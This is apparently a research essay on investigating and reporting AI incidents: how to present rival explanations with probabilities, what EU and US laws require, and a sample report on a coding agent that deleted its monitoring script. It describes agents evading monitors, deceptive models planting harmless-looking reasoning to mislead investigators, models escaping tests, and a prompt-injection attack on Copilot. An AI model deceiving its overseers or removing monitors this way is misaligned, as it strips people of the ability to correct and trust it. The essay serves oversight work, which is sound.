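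*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compares conformal lists with the labels that several experts gave the same cervical samples. The lists reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones.

It is also unclear how a person should act on a list without probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a conformal list is "underdefined", whereas calibrated probabilities lead to a definite best choice. Suppose the supplier learns only that its agent either misread an instruction or was reckless. The supplier can't tell from this whether to patch the prompt or retrain the agent. If the probability of a misreading is 90%, patching has an expected cost of 2.9 and retraining costs 10, so the supplier should patch the prompt. If the probability is 40%, the expected cost of patching rises to 12.4,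 so the supplier should retrain the agent.

The promised rate of 95% is an average over all incidents, so it could also hide the most serious mistakes. With the 10% cut-off, the supplier's list would leave out subversion, at 8%. If 4% of all incidents were subversion, an investigator could omit it every time and still meet the 95% target. Some versions of the method set the rate separately for each kind of case, but they need solved examples of each kind, and investigators have hardly any confirmed cases of subversion except those that researchers planted.

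### Arguing for one answer or for both

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) varied how many answers an AI tool explained. The tools were about as accurate as the people using them. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. All the assisted groups saw a recommendation and the tool's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation of the tool's first answer, and others saw explanations of its top two.

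Each group had about 100 people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the group that saw an explanation of one answer and the group that saw explanations of two, and neither group did significantly better than people who saw only the recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, for example, people averaged 82% accuracy on their own, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the first answer.

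The averages were similar, but explaining only the first answer made people more accurate when the tool was right. When the tool was wrong, this format made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but not on the book reviews, where most people could spot the tool's mistakes themselves.

The researchers also tried a compromise where the tool explained one answer when its confidence was high and two when it was low. People became less inclined to agree with the tool when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the logic questions, someone who rejected the tool's answer still had to find the right one among the other three. Similarly, an overseer who learns to doubt the leading explanation of an incident will still have to find the right one.

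*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off more directly. Participants judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. One group read a verdict and explanation from a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. Another read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Each group had only 16 people.

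| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguing both sides gained 21 points when the verdict was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If these rates held elsewhere, the two formats would do equally well when the adviser's verdict was right a share $p$ of the time, where

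$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$$

Giving a single explanation and arguing more than one side work equally well on average when the adviser is right 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, so a single explanation gave better results on average. The automated auditors described earlier were right far less than 60% of the time in single runs, so they should argue more than one side.

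The 60% figure also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. If following a wrong verdict is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, arguing both sides is better until the adviser is right about 86% of the time. The supplier would be in this position if the adviser gave only a harmless explanation and the agent was in fact subversive.

Much of the harm came from how easily ChatGPT could argue for something false. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated this as fact when arguing for the claim but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it, and some readers believed the false version. On other claims, both explanations supported the same answer, which revealed the answer to readers. Investigators could produce equally misleading lists if they wrote a persuasive case for every explanation regardless of the evidence.

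People who read the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those who read both arguments, but they took about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the single explanation. Adding the passages to the single explanation did not significantly improve accuracy when the verdict was wrong, although readers took as long as those who had only the passages. When a report states a conclusion and attaches the evidence, overseers may therefore not benefit from the evidence even if they read it.

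### The top of the list

A ranked list shows readers which candidate to look at first, and experts can rely too much on the order. Police fingerprint examiners search databases with software that returns a list of similar prints, usually with the most similar first. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, slipped thousands of altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. When a list contained the matching print, the researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

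The matching print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to pick a print near the top, even when the right one was further down. The software's match scores had no such effect. Some examiners have since proposed removing the scores and shuffling the lists.

Shuffling the explanations in a report on a model would discard useful information. The researchers deliberately made the order unreliable, but a competent investigator's first explanation should be right more often than her third. The report could instead list the explanations by how much damage they would imply, with their probabilities beside them, so that subversion comes first at 8%. This could make overseers overrate subversion if they respond to position more than to numbers, as the fingerprint examiners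 did. But overseers may pay more attention to the numbers than the examiners did, because match scores aren't probabilities and the doctors in the skin cancer study did respond to probabilities.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, published in 2025, notes that fingerprint database searches often return "close non-matches", prints that look very similar but belong to someone else. These make a false identification more likely. Similarly, an investigator who asks an AI agent for 50 possible motives and keeps those that best fit the log may end up with several that fit by coincidence.

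### From diagnoses to motives

Participants in several of these trials could learn how far to trust their adviser. Both Cresswell et al. and Bansal et al. told participants the right answer after each decision. One participant judging book reviews tried following the tool's advice, got two wrong and decided to read the reviews carefully instead. The supplier's managers may never find out why their agent switched off its limit, so they will have less chance to discover that an investigator is often wrong. They could rely on her reports too much or too little for years.

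Most of the trials also scored people on whether they picked the right answer, counting every mistake equally. A manager at the supplier who always assumes the model misread an instruction will usually be right, but patching the prompt each time costs more on average than retraining. A format that made her take subversion seriously more often than it occurs could lower her accuracy and still improve her decisions. The trials that found no advantage for lists therefore don't rule out an advantage for overseers.

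Step-by-step reasoning gave the best result in the radiology trial, but that result may be the hardest to reproduce. The reasoning probably helped because radiologists could compare each step with the scan. A board reading a chain of reasoning about an agent's motives can make a similar check only if the investigator includes the relevant parts of the transcript and the results of her experiments. Even then, few board members could judge an activation reading as a radiologist judges a scan. A safety team is better able to make these checks, so the results for doctors probably apply more to safety teams than to boards.

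The greatest difference is that a model may be trying to mislead the people who investigate it. In the skin cancer study, the faulty tool favoured a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis, which a doctor could sometimes recognise as absurd. A deceptive agent would leave evidence for an explanation that is both harmless and believable, for instance by writing in its chain of thought that it thought the spending limit was a blockage. An honest investigator might then rank the misread instruction first, and readers who accept the top-ranked explanation would believe what the agent intended.

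Conformal prediction offers no protection against a deceptive agent. Its guarantee depends on new cases resembling the solved ones, and the agent could make its case differ in a way that breaks the guarantee. Keeping subversion on the list of explanations would at least give a suspicious reader some support for her view. But none of these trials involved a subject trying to deceive the adviser, so they can't show how often readers of any format would notice the deception.

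## Consequences for audits and incident response

A developer whose model causes serious harm may have to report it to a regulator long before anyone knows why the model behaved as it did. The legal deadlines are measured in days, while Anthropic took six weeks to find out that its first explanation of the Mythos 5 attacks was wrong.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under a voluntary Code of Practice that several large developers have signed, the first report is due within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It should contain the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but a developer that doesn't yet have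 some of this information can say so. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must describe the incident in plain words and explain why it qualifies, but it can be very short and doesn't have to give a cause. The developer may amend it later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is modelled on the Californian law but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours.

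None of these rules requires a single explanation or a probability, so a developer could use any of the three forms of report. The European rules come closest to requiring an explanation. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the Code in 2025, the EU had not yet described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to use.

A less obvious problem with the Californian law is that the duty to report could depend on why the model acted. European law defines a serious incident by the harm done, whatever the model's motive. In California, one kind of critical safety incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a coding agent deleted its own developer's monitor, the developer might have to report it if the agent was evasive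 but not if it was confused, and investigators may not yet know which it was. The law doesn't specify how probable the deception has to be. A developer that settles on confusion in the first week may conclude that it has nothing to report. It would be safer for the developer to report the incident with the rival explanations listed, because it can amend the report afterwards.

### The first hours

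On the morning after the monitoring script disappeared, the software company knows only that the script is gone and its nightly build is faster. The company should act as if the agent was evading oversight, even though confusion may be the most likely explanation, because nobody has ruled out evasion and a day of precautions is little trouble. It can restore the script, stop the agent from deleting files and check what the agent did while nothing was recording it, which it would have no particular reason to check if it assumed confusion.

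These precautions have to be reversible, or acting on the worst explanation becomes too disruptive. Switching off the hospital supplier's ordering agent might leave a hospital short of stock. Requiring a person to approve each order protects against a subversive agent almost as well, and the supplier can drop the requirement the next day.

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). These measures made sense whether the models had deceived themselves or had made an honest mistake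 because of the prompt.

Software can do some of this work. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident, contains it, repairs the damage where it can and writes a rule to stop it from happening again. The system worked well in tests on coding agents. Like the filter on destructive commands, such a rule might not stop a subversive agent, so investigators should keep a case open even after the software has dealt with the incident.

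What the company saves in the first hours also determines which explanations anyone can test later. Besides the transcript and a copy of the files, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact version of the model, its settings, the logs of the software around it and the state of any tools it used. Much of this is lost by default, so one of the first steps should be to suspend automatic deletion. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and under agreements with some business customers it stored nothing. Where the agent used live outside services, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that another language model could simulate their responses in a replay.

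### The preliminary report

The preliminary report should name the explanations that fit and withhold a verdict. For the deleted script, a few sentences would do:

> The agent deleted the monitoring script during the night. It may have mistaken the script for clutter, or removed it to save time or to avoid being monitored. The company has not ruled out any of these explanations, and the agent cannot delete files until the company has done so.

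Readers will form their own view of which explanation is most likely, but they can learn from the last sentence how the company is treating the uncertainty. The report should also include the date of the next update, so that the cause isn't left "under investigation" indefinitely.

Anthropic's update of 31 August was closer to this than its July report. Anthropic wrote that its preliminary investigation pointed to motivated reasoning and recklessness, and that the test had contributed because the models were told they had no internet access. It then listed what it hadn't established, including how far the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs, and named the experiments it would use to find out. It published the results nine days later and didn't have to withdraw anything in the August update.

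Anthropic's letter to Congress went less well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic told legislators the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. A legislator might have acted on the letter before the correction arrived, for instance by deciding that rules for test environments were enough.

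### Choosing what to investigate

Once the agent can no longer delete files, the company still has to decide how to fix the agent and whether to warn others who use the same model. It should choose tests whose results could change one of those decisions. Replaying the task with the script labelled as the safety monitor is a good first test, because if the agent then left the script alone, the company could rely on a filter and better labels. An activation reading of "focused on speed" would be less useful, because it would fit both a shortcut and a well-disguised evasion.

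The decision about other users depends on how widespread the behaviour is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends looking for the conditions under which a model misbehaves, or at least the most harmful ones. For example, the paper reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and prompts hardly stopped it, but it cheated far less when playing against a human. More cheating against people would have been a worse sign.

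Some explanations can't be told apart from a single transcript. A model that declares a half-finished job complete may be trying to look successful, or it may not notice what is missing. If it does this more often when the work is hard to check, it is more likely trying to look successful. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes this kind of analysis, across many incidents, from reconstructing a single one, and describes the whole field as nascent.

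Ezell and colleagues propose a chain of causes that investigators can also use to generate hypotheses. It starts with system factors, which include the model's training, the agent's standing instructions and the software around the model. Next come contextual factors, such as a faulty tool or a web page with hostile instructions, and then cognitive errors, which include failures to carry out a choice correctly.

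The agent might have made that last kind of error when it deleted the script, meaning to delete a different file but mistyping the name. The company's list did not include this possibility.

The framework is less helpful for identifying motives. Ezell and colleagues avoid assuming that agents have human-like mental states, and they count both poor performance and the pursuit of an undesirable task as cognitive errors. Their case study concerns a 2025 finding by researchers that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway. The first explanation calls for separating the two kinds of text more clearly, while the second suggests a problem with how the model was trained to respond to attacks. The public record isn't enough to determine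 which happened, and the framework classes both as cognitive errors. Investigators who use it should therefore record separately what the model knew.

### The final report

The final report should state a conclusion, because by then the investigator knows more about the incident than anyone who will read it. It should also list the rival explanations that the evidence hasn't ruled out and the observations that would justify reopening the case. "New evidence" is too vague for this list. The observations have to be specific enough for somebody to notice, such as the same model removing a monitor at another company.

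Reporting the alternative explanations that have not been ruled out matters most when an overseer sees many reports. Suppose a developer closes 200 incidents in a year, and in each one investigators think a harmless explanation is most likely but give subversion a 5% probability. If those probabilities are well calibrated, about ten of the incidents were subversion. An overseer who read only the most likely explanations would not suspect this. If the probabilities were recorded, the developer could look for features that the most doubtful cases share.

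Corrections to a report should stay visible. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, the original and an update that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Each version had an appendix listing the differences. Incident reports could likewise include a short log of revisions.

### A sample report

The following report on the deleted script is an illustration with invented figures. The investigator has replayed the task 40 times under each of three conditions. The agent deleted the script in 24 runs when the task was unchanged, in 22 when a header identified the script as the safety monitor, and in 4 when the ten-minute target was removed.

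| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The agent probably removed the script to reach its target, knowing that the script had a purpose. |
| Current restrictions | The agent cannot delete files. This will remain so until the weight of evasion is below 2%. |
| Next test | Make the script record some other program, leave its six-minute running time and the target unchanged, and replay the task 40 times. |
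| Dissent | One investigator puts evasion at 28%. An evasive agent might spare the script once the target was gone, because it had lost its excuse. |
| Reopen the case if | The agent removes a monitor that costs it no time, or the same model removes a monitor elsewhere. |

| Explanation | Weight | Evidence for | Evidence against | Response if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 5–15% | The script had no header on the night | The agent read the script first; a header made little difference | Label monitors; hold deletions for approval |
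| Shortcut | 60–85% | Deletions nearly stopped without the target | None so far | Change what training rewards; hold deletions for approval |
| Evasion | 5–20% | The agent read the script first; a header did not deter it | Deletions nearly stopped without the target | Withdraw the agent; check its earlier work |
| Something else, such as a mistyped file name or an instruction from another tool | 5–20% | None specific | The logs show no such instruction | Keep the restrictions; look for new explanations |

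| Day | Revision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Preliminary report, with three explanations and no weights. |
| 4 | First weights: confusion 50%, shortcut 20%, evasion 25%, something else 5%. |
| 5 | The agent's answer to a question had probably repeated its chain of thought. Counted as one finding, the two gave confusion 55%, shortcut 25%, evasion 12%, something else 8%. |
| 11 | Replays completed. The leading explanation changed from confusion to a shortcut. |

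The investigator should attach the guesses she used to calculate the ranges. She put the joint probability of the results from the two altered sets of replays at 64% if the agent was taking a shortcut, 8% to 32% if it was evasive, 1.5% to 6% if it was confused and 10% to 50% if the cause was something else. She combined these guesses with the weights from day 5 and rounded to the nearest five points to get the ranges. With the middle guesses (16% for evasion, 3% for confusion and 25% for something else), the probabilities before rounding are 74% for the shortcut, 9% for evasion, 8% for confusion and 9% for something else.

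The range for evasion is wide, but all of it lies above 2%, so narrowing it wouldn't change the current restrictions. The next test could change them. Suppose the probability that the agent would keep deleting the altered script is 80% if it was confused or taking a shortcut, 10% if it was evasive, and 50% if it had some other reason. If the agent keeps deleting the script, the probability of evasion falls from 9% to about 1% and the company can relax the restrictions. If the agent leaves the script alone, the probability rises to about 28%. The dissenting investigator would still put it at about 5% after the reassuring result, so the company should decide whose figure to use before running the test.

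The company's leaders can read just the first table and the row on evasion. The safety team needs the whole table of explanations because it is responsible for the responses and will run the next test. An outside auditor should start with the dissent and the revisions, then ask for the transcripts and the guesses behind the ranges. A regulator also needs the chain of events, the harm done and any sign that other companies are exposed, most of which this sample leaves out.

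### When an auditor agrees for a different reason

An incident investigator starts with something a model did, while an auditor usually starts with a developer's claim that its models are safe enough. People who agree with that claim may not notice that they disagree about why it is true.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It supported this with three separate claims: the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, undetected severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable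 enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate. It would also hide the part that matters most for the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, capable of causing one and able to get past the safeguards. A developer and an auditor could arrive at the same risk in different ways:

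| | Misaligned | Capable | Gets past safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Auditor | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

If the next model is more capable and both now put the second figure at 50%, the developer's estimate stays at 0.1%, but the auditor's rises to 5%. An overseer who had read only the shared conclusion would have had no warning that one of the two arguments was about to fail.

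METR had relied on limited capability before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk was very low, partly for that reason, but doubted that Anthropic would notice misaligned reasoning. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several of the supporting claims weak but again agreed with the conclusion, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring about common failures, but it provides little evidence about a model that would wait for a better opportunity.

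In its August argument, Anthropic judged undetected pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which it thought made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support the stronger conclusion only if they are at least partly independent, which they would not be if, for example, they all depended on the models not recognising tests.

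People can also agree about risk but disagree about what should happen next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An overseer deciding whether to prepare for stricter measures needs the second finding more than the first.

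An auditor should therefore rank the reasons for a conclusion by how much it depends on them, and re-estimate the risk with each one removed. The developer can then also see which changes would make the audit out of date. METR's October conclusion, for instance, would need to be reassessed as soon as Anthropic had a substantially more capable model, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Readers also need to know what the auditor could see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A later audit, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had wider access but more restrictions on what it could publish.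 METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR's assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows outsiders how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, although it doesn't let them check that conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such trust. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Listing rival explanations with weights would only partly answer this objection, because the weights are judgements too. But outsiders can dispute a stated weight and ask what evidence would change it.

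### What the fuller report costs

Adding the remaining possible explanations to a finished report takes an afternoon, but ruling one out may take weeks. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that forensics takes a lot of work and that a flood of false alarms would make it unworkable. Companies will have to reserve full investigations for the incidents where the worst remaining explanation would be most harmful, and close the others with a wide range of explanations still open and precautions that take little effort.

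A quick search for related incidents can miss some, and a thorough one can take a lot of work. The quick search behind Anthropic's July report missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as the four already known.

Lawyers may object to putting probabilities on explanations. If a company writes that evasion has a 5% to 20% chance of being the explanation, keeps the agent in service and turns out to be wrong, the figure will appear in any lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages developers from documenting incidents fully. A developer worried about liability may prefer to report one harmless explanation, or a list too vague to be held to. California law offers some protection, because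 its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A dated record of the evidence, the dissent and the precautions would help a developer show both. Regulators could go further by promising not to treat a disclosed rival explanation as an admission.

Small probabilities are also easy to misread in public. One newspaper could report the sample's 5% to 20% as an AI plotting against its owners, and another could report that investigators had largely cleared it. Axios dropped the word "appeared" from Anthropic's July account, so the press probably wouldn't preserve a range either. A public summary could instead state the remaining uncertainty together with the restriction it led to: "The company cannot yet exclude that the agent was avoiding its monitor, so the agent is not allowed to delete files." The company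 can give the exact figures to the regulator and the auditor. Leaving evasion out of the public summary would be riskier, because the company would seem to have concealed it once the fuller report leaked.

AI agents could make all of this cheaper. They already search transcripts, and researchers have used language models to infer candidate causes from written incident reports. The *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its own models. But if the hypothesis is that a model deceives its overseers, a closely related model is a poor choice as the only investigator, because it may share the same habits of reasoning. A company can also use a model from another developer and have people read a random sample of the cases that the agents dismissed.

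Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An agent's report should therefore link every claim to the place in the transcript or the replay that supports it, so that a reviewer can check the claim in a minute or two without having to trust the agent.
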